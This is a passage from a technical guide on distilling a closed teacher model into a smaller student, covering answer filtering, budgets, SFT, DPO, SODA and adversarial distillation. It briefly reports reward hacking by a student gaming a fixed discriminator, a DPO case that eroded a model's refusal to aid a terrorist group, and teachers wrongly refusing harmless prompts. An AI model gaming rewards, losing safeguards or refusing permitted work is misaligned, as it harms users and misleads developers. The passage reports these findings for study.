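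Fresh answers are the easiest to set up and can be reused for another student. Rewrites need a longer prompt for every attempt, and they go out of date as the student changes. Restating uses local computing time but no further teacher calls, so it suits prompts on which the student always fails or assigns an especially low probability to the teacher's answer.

### How many answers to buy, and which to keep

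Buying several answers to the same prompt lets the developer discard the wrong ones or train on more than one good solution. Guha and colleagues compared one, four and sixteen answers per question. With science questions, all the combinations they tried had average scores between 34.2% and 36.2%. Sixteen answers to each of a few questions worked about as well as one answer to each of many, which is useful when good prompts are scarce.

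Their results on filtering are more surprising. For mathematics, they generated 63,200 answers and compared filters, training each time on 31,600 of the answers that remained. Training on a random half gave an average of 64.8% on the mathematics tests, compared with 61.4% for answers that a GPT model had verified. Other filters did best for programming and science, but no filter clearly beat training on everything. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) reports a similar result from sampling sixteen answers per prompt. Students did worse when the experimenters replaced the wrong answers with repeats of the correct ones.

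One likely reason is that filtering removes variety and the hardest questions along with the errors. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) separated the effect of removing errors from the effect of losing answers on a set of multiple-choice questions about dates. Students trained on answers that people had checked step by step did 5% to 8% better than those trained on the same number of answers with only the final choice checked. But the stricter check rejected more answers, and students trained on everything that passed the looser check did 5% to 11% better than those trained on everything that passed the stricter one.

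These findings do not justify always keeping wrong answers. A long mathematical solution with a wrong result can still contain many good steps, but a wrong decision about a caregiver gives the student little else to learn from. Errors also matter more when the teacher's answer is used as the preferred one in a preference pair, because training then favors it over the student's answer, which may have been right.

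Each method of checking has its own gaps:

| Check | What it lets through | What it wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer | Lucky guesses and faulty working that ends correctly | Correct answers in an unexpected form |
| Software tests | Code that fails on cases the tests omit | Code that follows a different valid convention |
| Majority vote among answers | Errors that the teacher usually makes | Correct answers that it rarely finds |
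| Another model as judge | Persuasive mistakes, and errors the judge would also make | Unusual but valid solutions |

Guessing is a serious problem with multiple-choice questions. If a teacher solves 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, about a tenth of all its answers will be lucky guesses, or one in seven of the answers that pass. Open answers allow a stricter test. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) required each physics solution to end in a Python function. They usually ran the function on five inputs and checked that the results matched a reference to within a millionth. They sampled five solutions per problem and kept only those that passed.

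When several answers are correct, the developer can choose the one that best suits the student. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection*, tested this with two 1.5B models. They took up to four teacher solutions, kept the correct ones and chose the one that overlapped most with the student's likely tokens. If all were wrong, they could show the teacher the known answer and ask for a natural derivation. The chosen solution replaced one of the student's two attempts in each step of on-policy distillation.

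Choosing among teacher solutions improved the student's scores only slightly. The student made four attempts at each of the 30 problems on each exam, or 120 attempts per exam. When trained without teacher solutions, it got 47 attempts right on AIME 2024 and 32 on AIME 2025. Choosing from four teacher solutions raised these scores to 48 and 35. Choosing from two, with the known answer as a fallback, gave 36 on AIME 2025. Using a single teacher solution, with no choice, gave 45 and 31, slightly worse than using none.

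The training method needs the teacher's probabilities, but a developer with a closed teacher can imitate its selection of answers by computing each correct answer's perplexity under the student. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) offers a more direct test that also needs only the teacher's text. The developer gives the student the first part of a teacher's solution, has the student finish it several times, and counts how often it reaches the right answer.

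### A worked budget

Suppose a developer buys four answers to each of 10,000 prompts, and each answer is 1,000 tokens long. Prices vary widely between models, but at $10 per million output tokens, these 40 million tokens would cost $400, not counting the smaller cost of the prompts. If 70% of the answers pass the check, the developer has 28,000 positive examples at about 1.4 cents each.

Hidden reasoning can raise the cost considerably because providers normally charge for it as output. If the teacher writes 3,000 hidden tokens before each answer, the total is $1,600, or 5.7 cents per positive.

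The number of prompts with at least one usable answer is harder to predict. If every attempt had the same 70% chance of passing, four attempts per prompt would produce a usable answer for 9,919 of 10,000 prompts. If the teacher always solved 70% of the prompts and never solved the others, that number would be only 7,000. Real teachers fall somewhere between. In the best-of-N experiment, a single answer was correct on 43.4% of the prompts, and at least one of four answers was correct on 66.7%. With equal chances on every prompt, four answers would have reached 90%.

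A developer who needs only one positive per prompt can therefore save money by buying one answer first and asking again only after a failure. With at most four attempts per prompt, this takes between 14,170 and 19,000 answers under the two assumptions, costs $142 to $190, and covers the same prompts as buying four answers for each. Showing the teacher the known answer after a failure saves more. In the same experiment, one ordinary answer plus one such retry after a failure covered 68.4% of the prompts, slightly more than four ordinary answers did, and used fewer than 1.6 answers per prompt on average.

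### Faults to look for in the data

However, once the teacher has seen the reference answer as a hint, checking its final result no longer shows that its working is sound. Zhang, Yan and colleagues found that when their student saw only the answer, it sometimes reached the right result through flawed or incomplete steps. A developer who uses such hints should have someone read a sample of the working, or have a model check each step without seeing the reference. Answers written with a hint can also mention it, so it is worth searching them for phrases such as "the reference solution".

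Some requests to the teacher produce no usable answer. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes giving GPT-5-mini questions with their answers and asking for a short account of the reasoning. After two tries, 266 examples still had no valid account, and the experimenters kept them without one. Blank or cut-off answers like these can teach a student to skip its reasoning.

Refusals are easy to miss in tasks without a known answer, because a judge may accept a polite one. If the teacher wrongly refuses harmless prompts, a student trained on its replies will too. The teacher may also name itself or its maker, and the student may learn to tell users that it is ChatGPT or Claude. A text search finds most refusals and most answers that name the teacher or its maker, and the developer can then remove them or ask the teacher again.

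Near-copies of test questions in the training data distort the evaluation most, because they make the student look better than it is. Guha and colleagues removed training examples that closely resembled their test questions, and held back four tests until all the choices about the data were final. It is cheapest to remove near-copies before paying for answers. Searching for similar text will not catch every near-copy in a developer's own records. In the home-care case, one shift can produce a thousand decisions that share most of their details, so all the decisions about a shift should go into either the training set or the test set.

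## Training on the teacher's answers, alone or paired with the student's own

A developer with a checked set of teacher answers can train the student on them alone with SFT, or pair each one with a worse answer and use DPO. DPO takes more computing time but needs no extra teacher answers. In some experiments it improves on SFT, and in others it makes the student worse. The result depends heavily on where the worse answers come from.

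### What SFT leaves out

SFT raises the log-probability of the teacher's answer, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. At each position, an update raises the score of the teacher's token and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its probability.

SFT therefore treats harmless alternatives and mistakes alike. Suppose the teacher's answer begins with "Reject", and the student might have written "Decline", which means the same thing, or "Approve", which is wrong. SFT lowers the probability of each word only according to how likely the student was to write it. SFT also trains only on text the teacher wrote, so it never directly lowers the probability of the bad reasons the student tends to give after "Approve".

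### The DPO loss and its gradient

DPO adds those examples. Each positive $y^+$ has a negative $y^-$, and a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a copy of the student from the start of DPO, serves as the baseline. The loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right],$$

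with $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. Each logarithm in the brackets is a log-ratio, which shows how much more or less likely an answer has become since DPO began. The margin $m$ is above zero when the positive has gained on the negative. Developers often set the constant $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1. The gradient is

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y^+\mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y^-\mid x)\big].$$

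Training moves the parameters against this gradient. The $y^+$ term acts like SFT on the positive, and the $y^-$ term acts like SFT on the negative with the sign reversed. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights the pair. It starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs the student already separates well have little further influence. $\beta$ scales the update and controls how soon the weight shrinks. At $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratios must differ by about 30 before the weight drops to 0.05.

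The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. With $\beta = 0.1$, very different outcomes can therefore have the same loss:

| Positive's log-ratio | Negative's log-ratio | Margin | Loss | Change in the positive's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 7.4 times as likely |
| −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.37 times as likely |

In the second row, the teacher's answer has lost almost two-thirds of its probability, but the DPO loss is just as low because the negative answer's probability fell further.

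### How both answers can become less likely

Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability during training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier works on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both answers toward zero. That probability must shift to other text, and the DPO loss does not control which text. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a case from Razin and colleagues in which Gemma-2B-it at first refused to help a terrorist group infiltrate a government agency. DPO moved probability away from the model's refusals, and it could then comply.

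One cause is a side effect of training a student to make certain text less likely. For example, a student might give "approve" a probability of 0.6, "reject" 0.3 and a format-breaking token 0.1. An update that targets only the format-breaking token, to lower its probability, raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so "approve" gains most. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. "Reject" becomes less likely even though the update did not target it. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this the squeezing effect and attributes it to badly applied gradient ascent, the type of update that lowers the probability of chosen text.

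In DPO, the push toward the positive answer offsets this at the first token where the two answers differ, but nothing offsets it in the rest of the negative answer. Because the same parameters produce both answers, lowering the probability of the negative's remaining tokens can also lower the probability of similar tokens in the positive. The problem is therefore worst when the two answers are alike, as *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) notes.

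Pairs can also interfere with one another. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measured the effects of single updates on 64 prompts. An update on one pair made the positive answer more likely and the negative less likely, but it also raised the probability of answers similar in meaning to the positive. With many pairs combined, the updates from one pair affected similar answers in others, which could explain why some positives became less likely.

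The simplest remedy is to add an SFT term for the positive to the DPO loss. With a weight of 0.1, this term would be 0.3 lower for the outcome in the table where the positive gained than for the other outcome. Razin and colleagues had more success removing pairs whose answers are too similar in the model's internal representations. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) instead adds a term that keeps the pair's total probability roughly constant. With any of these remedies, it makes sense to record the positive's log-probability as well as the loss during training.

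### SODA

*SODA* (April 2026) is the simplest full recipe for pairing a closed teacher's answers with the student's own. Chen and colleagues started with about 192,000 chat prompts and GPT-5-Chat's answers to them. Before any training, each student wrote one answer to every prompt, which took less than half an hour on four GPUs. The researchers then warmed up each student with three passes of SFT on the teacher's answers. Starting from the warmed-up model, they ran one pass of DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, using the student's earlier answers as the negatives and the warmed-up model as the reference.

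GPT-4o judged the results by rating each student answer and one of its own answers from 1 to 10. The score is the student's share of the two ratings, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. The paper also names a 14B student but gives scores only for four students of 3B to 8B. On held-out prompts from the same source, where the teacher scored 51.7, they were:

| Student | Untrained | SFT | Adversarial | SODA |
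|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.8 |

The adversarial method trains a second model to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's, and rewards the student when that model classifies its answers as the teacher's. Training the 7B student this way took about 40 hours on eight H100 GPUs and used 50.4 GB of memory per GPU, compared with 4 hours and 36.6 GB for SODA.

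On this measure, the Qwen 3B student closed 58% of the gap to its teacher with SODA and 29% with SFT. On three other sets of chat prompts, SFT barely changed the two Qwen students' average scores, while SODA raised all four students by 2.0 to 3.5 points.

These scores are weak evidence of accuracy. The 8B student slightly outscored GPT-5-Chat, which suggests that the judge cannot reliably tell strong chat answers apart. Chen and colleagues also took the figures for the untrained models, SFT and the adversarial method from an earlier paper. SODA's students had an extra pass over the teacher's answers, and they did not test how much another pass of SFT would have helped.

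The choice of negatives mattered about as much as the choice of method. The table gives scores on the same chat prompts for the two 3B students:

| Negatives | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own, from before training | 49.2 | 49.1 |
| Student's own, resampled at step 100 | 48.5 | 48.1 |
| Student's own, resampled at step 200 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
| Untrained student from the other family | 48.0 | 48.2 |
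| Deliberately bad answers from GPT-4o-mini | 47.7 | 46.9 |
| None (SFT) | 47.5 | 47.6 |

Newer samples did worse, which is surprising because they show the student's current mistakes. Chen and colleagues argue that a partly trained student writes answers closer to the teacher's, so there is less contrast within each pair and less certainty that the student's answer is the worse one.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a theoretical result. If the positives are fixed and the negatives always come from the current student, DPO with a small $\beta$ is approximately SFT on the positives plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the paper's tests on an 8B model, the two kinds of training gave nearly the same results. In the *SODA* table, the scores after late resampling are also close to those for SFT.

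### Negatives from smaller models

Some of the same researchers tested SODA's recipe again in October 2026, on tasks with automatic checks. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, trained Qwen2.5 students of 7B to 72B on programs by GPT-4o that had passed their tests. After SFT on 75,752 prompts, they ran DPO on 24,248 others. They kept the positives the same and changed only the source of the negatives, all of which failed at least one test. As a control, they gave some students more SFT on the same positives instead of DPO. The scores are the average success rate, in percent, over four sampled answers to each of 5,000 problems:

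| Student | SFT | More SFT | DPO, untrained student's failures | DPO, failures after SFT | DPO, best smaller model's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 54.6 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 59.6 | 58.2 | 62.6 |
| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 63.9 | 63.1 | 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.9 | 65.1 | 67.5 |

For the 7B and 14B students, DPO on their own failures gave worse results than SFT alone. The last column shows only the best of several smaller models, but in all 18 pairings of a student with a smaller model, the smaller model's negatives beat both kinds of self-generated negatives. The 7B student's best negatives came from a 0.5B model, which also cut the estimated cost of generating them by a factor of 12.

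The harm was mostly to the reliability of sampled answers. When the 7B student always chose its most likely token, it solved 58.8% of the problems after SFT, 58.9% after DPO on the untrained student's failures, and 60.5% after DPO on the 0.5B model's failures. In mathematics, where DeepSeek-R1 was the teacher, the differences on MATH-500 were smaller than in programming. The 7B student averaged 78.5% after SFT, 79.2% after more SFT, and 80.2% with a 1.5B model's failures as negatives. On AIME, the differences were mostly larger. The same student averaged 10.8% after SFT, 14.2% with the untrained student's failures, and 22.9% with the 1.5B model's. AIME has few problems, though, and the student averaged only 11.7% with a 3B model's failures.

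Cai and colleagues also changed the negatives. The 7B student scored 57.4% when they were replaced with gibberish of the same length, 58.7% with wrong programs written for other prompts, and 58.5% with wrong programs written for the same prompt. For that student, the gain apparently did not come from correcting specific mistakes. The larger students did somewhat better when the negatives matched their prompts.

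The most useful negatives were wrong programs that the student was unlikely to write. After SFT, the 7B student assigned a typical probability of 0.91 to each token of its own failures, compared with 0.69 for the 0.5B model's failures. In a more direct test, Cai and colleagues took eight failures per prompt from a 1.5B model and chose among them by their probability under a 14B student. Favoring the less probable failures gave 63.1%, compared with 61.9% for the more probable ones. When a student's wrong program is nearly correct, it shares most of its code with a correct one, so training against it probably also makes the student less likely to write good code.

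This conflicts with *SODA*'s argument that negatives should come from the student. The chat experiments compared the student's answers with those of a similar-sized model and with deliberately damaged text, but not with a smaller model's ordinary answers. The tasks also differ, since a chat judge may penalize the student's usual style, which the student's own answers show best, whereas a program either passes its tests or fails.

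Negatives can also be too easy. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (Tanna and Jindal, 2026) used correct answers to medical exam questions as positives and random wrong options as negatives. Qwen2.5-7B gave the exact answer to 77.5% of 500 test questions after SFT but only 63.0% after DPO. For the 3.8B Phi-3-mini, the figures were 68.0% and 60.0%. Llama-3.2-3B, initially the weakest of the three, did better with DPO (64.0%) than with SFT (57.0%). Each DPO result comes from a single run.

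Qwen's DPO loss fell to 0.03 during that training. At $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratios of the two answers in a pair with this loss differ by about 35, which means the student had learned to separate positives from negatives almost perfectly. Its answers still got worse, so a low DPO loss is not evidence that training has worked.

### One teacher answer as an anchor

In the method Kou and colleagues published in January 2026, the student ranks its own answers. The student first goes through SFT. For each further prompt, the teacher writes one answer, the anchor, and the student writes several candidates. Kou and colleagues call the method positive-unlabeled because it treats the anchor as a known positive and leaves the candidates unlabeled, since some of them may also be good.

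The student sees the prompt, the anchor and one candidate, and gives the candidate a score $s_k$. It also scores the anchor against itself, which gives a baseline $s^*$. With $r_k = s_k - s^*$, the label for candidate $k$ is

$$D(k) = \frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_k = \sigma(\gamma r_k)\, e^{r_k/\tau}.$$

The constants $\gamma$ and $\tau$ control how strongly the labels favor the best candidates. Suppose the anchor scores 1.0 and three candidates score 0.95, 0.6 and 0.2. With Kou and colleagues' $\tau$ of 1.2 and $\gamma$ set to 1 for illustration, the labels are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.17. Training then shifts the student's relative probabilities for the three candidates toward these labels, with a penalty for moving far from the SFT model. The anchor affects the scores, but the student does not train on it again at this stage.

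An open-weight Qwen3 model with 235B parameters judged the trained students' answers against GPT-4o's. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which it preferred Qwen2.5-7B's answers, adjusted for length. Kou and colleagues do not name the teacher.

| Training | Constrained writing | Other writing | Counting problems | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 45.2 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 58.3 |
| SFT, then more SFT | 33.7 | 38.7 | 53.3 | 65.8 |
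| SFT, then DPO on teacher–student pairs | 44.7 | 43.2 | 45.2 | 44.2 |
| SFT, then DPO on the student's ranking | 41.7 | 47.2 | 49.2 | 59.8 |
| SFT, then positive-unlabeled labels | 55.3 | 54.3 | 57.3 | 70.9 |

The positive-unlabeled labels did best on all four tasks, while DPO with the teacher's answer as positive and the student's as negative did worse than SFT alone on all four. The student had already been through SFT when it wrote those negatives, as it had in Cai and colleagues' weakest DPO results. More SFT hurt writing but helped mathematics, so it is a serious alternative for tasks with definite answers. However, the mathematics results measure a judge's preferences rather than accuracy, which the experimenters could have measured directly.

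The method depends on the student scoring good answers higher than bad ones. Kou and colleagues prove that the labels keep the order of the student's scores, but they do not prove that the order is right. If the student gives a fluent wrong answer a high score, training makes that answer more likely, and nothing outside the student corrects it. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that a weak student may rank answers poorly, especially when a task needs fine judgment.

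Their results with LLaVA-7B, a model that answers questions about images, show that training a student on its own scores can make it worse. Its win rate on multiple-choice questions was 13.1% after SFT. Ordinary reinforcement learning on its own anchor-based scores lowered this to 9.0%, while the positive-unlabeled labels raised it to 14.6%. These softer labels may limit the damage from bad scores because even a candidate with a low score keeps some weight. Before using the method, a developer can have the student rank a few hundred answers whose correctness is known and count how often it puts a right answer above a wrong one.

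### Pairs of weak answers

All of these methods use the teacher's answer as the example of good work. But Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference in quality between two answers can improve a model even when neither is better than what the model already writes.

The first test used section headings. Llama-3.2-3B wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO that preferred answers with three headings to answers with two raised it to 81.1, far more than in any answer in the data. Reversing the preference reduced it to 1.1, and pairing answers with equal numbers of headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

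In the main experiment, the model being trained was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had already been through SFT on strong data. Geng and colleagues used answers from one small model as positives and answers from an even smaller one as negatives, without checking individual pairs. The averages below cover eleven tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and other skills:

| Training pairs | Average score of the model behind the positives | Tülu 8B after DPO |
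|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs, chosen by GPT-4o | – | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap sets matched the original one, for which GPT-4o's judgments alone cost about $10,000. However, its positives came from Qwen2.5-3B, which was stronger than the Tülu model on MATH, scoring 63.1% against 31.2%. Training raised Tülu's score to 42.6%. The results with Llama-3.2-3B are better evidence for the hypothesis. That model scored below Tülu on the GSM8K arithmetic problems, at 75.7% against 76.0%, but training on its answers as positives still raised Tülu to 81.5%.

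Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple classifier, where $\theta^*$ is the direction in parameter space that classifies everything correctly. The stronger and weaker sources of labels have their own directions, whose cosines with $\theta^*$ are $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$. Subtracting the weaker source's direction from the stronger one's leaves a component of $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$ along $\theta^*$, which is positive even if both sources are poor. The sources' errors add noise, but in high dimensions this noise is usually almost unrelated to the student's own errors. A student trained for too long eventually fits the noise.

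Across 21 combinations of Qwen2.5 models, results improved as the quality gap between the preferred and rejected answers grew, then leveled off at about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. But pairing answers from the 72B model with answers from the 32B or 14B model left the student worse than before training, and the probabilities of both answers fell during training. This is probably because the rejected answers were also much better than the student's own, so DPO trained it to avoid good answers.

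### The positive's quality or the contrast

Pan and colleagues started from the same Tülu model and reached a different conclusion. They used a reward model, which scores answers, to sort several answers to each prompt by quality, then measured the effect on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test with an automatic judge. Improving the preferred answers while keeping their gap to the rejected ones roughly constant raised the score by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the preferred answers the same added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. *AIR* (2025) also controlled for the gap and found that pairs with high-scoring preferred answers beat pairs with low-scoring preferred answers by 9.35 points.

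Pan and colleagues disagree with Geng and colleagues less than it seems. The large effects Pan and colleagues report are in judged chat. On GSM8K, improving the positives from low quality to the best available raised the score only from 79.3% to 80.4%. Geng and colleagues also found that the AlpacaEval 2 score depended heavily on the positives. It was 36.1 when the 3B model wrote them and 15.8 when the 1.5B model did.

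Cai and colleagues' results limit Pan and colleagues' other conclusion, that the quality of the negatives matters little. With the positives fixed, the choice of negatives changed the 7B student's programming score by almost six points. The score depended on how likely the student was to write the negatives, whereas Pan and colleagues had varied how bad the negatives were.

A formula from Pan and colleagues explains why both sides of the pair matter. If positives and negatives come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

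$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ and negatives from the reference model, this is exactly the distribution of the positives, so the teacher's quality limits the student's. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is raised to the tenth power, and a small but consistent difference can take the student far beyond both answers in the pair. This helps explain the 81 headings. Likewise, if the teacher's answers are consistently longer than the student's, DPO may make the student write even longer answers than the teacher.

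No experiment here varies both the quality of a frontier teacher's answers and the source of the negatives. The evidence suggests that a closed teacher's answers are most valuable when they demonstrate something the student cannot yet do, and that weak pairs can be enough to bring out skills the student partly has.

### Which method suits which case

SFT is the best starting point for almost any student that has not yet learned the task or its output format. It is often enough for a narrow task with a fallible teacher, such as home-care scheduling, where the teacher agreed with the human scheduler 86.6% of the time and the untrained 8B student 70.5%. If the teacher's and student's errors were independent, the two would disagree on 35% of decisions, and the student would be right in 27% of those disagreements. When the student is right, DPO on unchecked pairs would train it to prefer the teacher's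 wrong decision.

SODA takes few resources to try for general chat, where the teacher's answer is nearly always better. The student should generate the negatives before SFT, and the developer should compare the result with that of the same amount of additional SFT. Chen and colleagues expect the method to weaken for students of around 72B, which can sometimes match the teacher.

For programming, mathematics and other tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, wrong answers from a smaller model in the same family make better negatives. Checking both answers also removes pairs in which the teacher was wrong or the smaller model was right. If DPO lowers the probability the model gives to the positive answers, or its score on held-out tasks, the developer can go back to the SFT model.

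The positive-unlabeled method suits tasks such as writing, where many answers are good and treating the student's answer as a negative may penalize a good one. It is a poor choice for a student that cannot recognize a good answer. Pairs of weak answers suit a developer who has already done SFT and has little money left for the teacher. If both models are open-weight with permissive licenses, this stage also avoids the closed provider's restrictions on training.

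## Correcting the student on its own attempts when the teacher returns only text

SFT and DPO use the teacher's answers as examples of work that is good from start to finish. Those answers don't show the student how to continue after making a mistake. Several methods try to fix this by giving the student feedback on its own text.

### How errors grow with length

The problem is older than chat models. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied models that learn to act from demonstrations, and showed that their mistakes can grow with the square of a task's length. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and the student errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step as long as it is in a situation like those the teacher demonstrated. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the student somewhere unfamiliar and it gets every later step wrong too. A first mistake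 at step $t$ then spoils $T-t+1$ steps. The chance that the first mistake comes at any given step is at most $\varepsilon$, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

With an error rate of 2% a step, the exact figures are:

| Steps | Attempts with no error | Average wrong steps, no recovery | Average wrong steps, immediate recovery |
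|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 36% | 18.8 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 13% | 57.5 | 2.0 |

About 36% of 50-step attempts ($0.98^{50}$) contain no error, whether or not the student can recover from one. Its ability to recover determines how much goes wrong in the other 64%.

The student's extra loss can grow linearly with the length of an attempt if the student has learned what to do in the situations it actually gets into. In Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in those situations, and $u$ is the most loss that one wrong step can add if the teacher takes over right after it. Compare an attempt in which the student takes the first $t$ steps and the teacher takes the rest with one in which the student takes $t+1$ steps. They differ only in who takes step $t+1$, so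 the expected extra loss is at most $u$ times the chance of an error at that step. Adding up these differences over all $T$ steps gives at most $uT\varepsilon$. When the teacher could recover from any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small and the loss grows in proportion to length. When a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the growth is quadratic again.

The same paper introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to train such a student. The student first learns from the teacher's demonstrations and then attempts the task itself. The teacher labels every situation the student reached with the action the teacher would have taken there. The student then trains on these labels and all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. Ross and colleagues used DAgger to steer a car in a racing game, with a person providing the labels, and to play Super Mario Bros., with a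 planning program providing them. DAgger beat earlier methods in both games.

The quadratic result is a worst case, and it depends partly on how the student learns. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyzed training with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses. They assumed that the student can represent the teacher's policy exactly, uses the same parameters at every step, and learns from a teacher that always acts the same way in the same situation. The student's shortfall then grows at most linearly with length when every step can earn a reward. When the total reward has a fixed maximum, as with one mark for a final answer, the bound doesn't grow with length. Under these conditions, labels on the student's own attempts don't improve the worst case.

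In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not increase with length, which is consistent with the theory. But a developer can't rely on this guarantee, because a 4B or 8B student almost certainly can't represent a frontier teacher's policy exactly.

### On-policy distillation with the teacher's probabilities

On-policy distillation resembles DAgger, except that the teacher supplies probabilities instead of a single action. The student writes an answer. At each position, the teacher computes its probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and what the student has written so far. Training reduces the reverse KL divergence between the student $\pi_S$ and the teacher $\pi_T$ at that position,

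$$\sum_{v}\pi_S(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The sum is zero only when the two models give the same probabilities. A cheaper version looks only at the token the student actually wrote, and gives it a reward of $\log(\pi_T/\pi_S)$.

The home-care student from the earlier example gave "approve" a probability of 0.6, "reject" 0.3 and a format-breaking token 0.1. If the teacher gives them 0.1, 0.89 and 0.01, the rewards are −1.79 for "approve", +1.09 for "reject" and −2.30 for the format-breaking token. This feedback applies to the exact word where the student went wrong.

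A closed teacher doesn't supply these probabilities. DAgger needs only the teacher's chosen action, which is text, but applying it token by token would take a separate call for every token in every attempt. The text-only substitutes therefore mostly rely on judgments of whole answers.

### Learning to tell the teacher's answers from the student's

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) replace the missing probabilities with a discriminator, a second model that learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. They call this generative adversarial distillation, and it is the adversarial method that the *SODA* experiments used for comparison.

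The discriminator begins as a copy of the student with an extra layer that gives an answer one score, $D$. Ye and colleagues first collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to about 200,000 chat prompts. In a warm-up pass over this data, the student went through SFT while the discriminator learned to reduce

$$-\log\sigma\big(D(y_{\text{teacher}})-D(y_{\text{student}})\big),$$

which is small when it scores the teacher's answer well above the student's. In the main stage, the student writes new answers, the discriminator scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The discriminator then trains on the new answers too, so it keeps up with the student.

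This last step was essential. With a discriminator that stayed fixed after its own training, the student began writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens after about 300 steps. This is reward hacking, in which training raises the score without improving the answers. Ye and colleagues saw no such drift over thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning.

On the GPT-4o-judged scale from the *SODA* tests, the largest student, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after SFT and 52.1 after adversarial training, slightly above the teacher's 51.7. In almost all comparisons, human raters also preferred the adversarially trained students more than half the time. The SFT student shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the adversarially trained student did but scored lower, so closer copying of the teacher's phrasing did not produce a higher score. However, the researchers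 kept the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score for each method, which makes all the trained students look somewhat better than they are.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, worked out what an ideal discriminator learns. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, its score is

$$D(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

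where $q$ is the distribution of the student answers it trained on. The constant $c(x)$ has no effect, because the update compares answers to the same prompt. If $q$ is the current student, the score is the sum over the whole answer of the token rewards in on-policy distillation. The discriminator thus estimates from text what the closed teacher withholds, but it gives one number per answer and no indication of where the student went wrong.

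Because $q$ in the formula changes after every update, the discriminator can lose its ability to recognize a bad kind of answer that the student has temporarily stopped writing. To counter this, Ma and colleagues keep a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons and draw half of each discriminator batch from it. The student still trains only on its newest answers.

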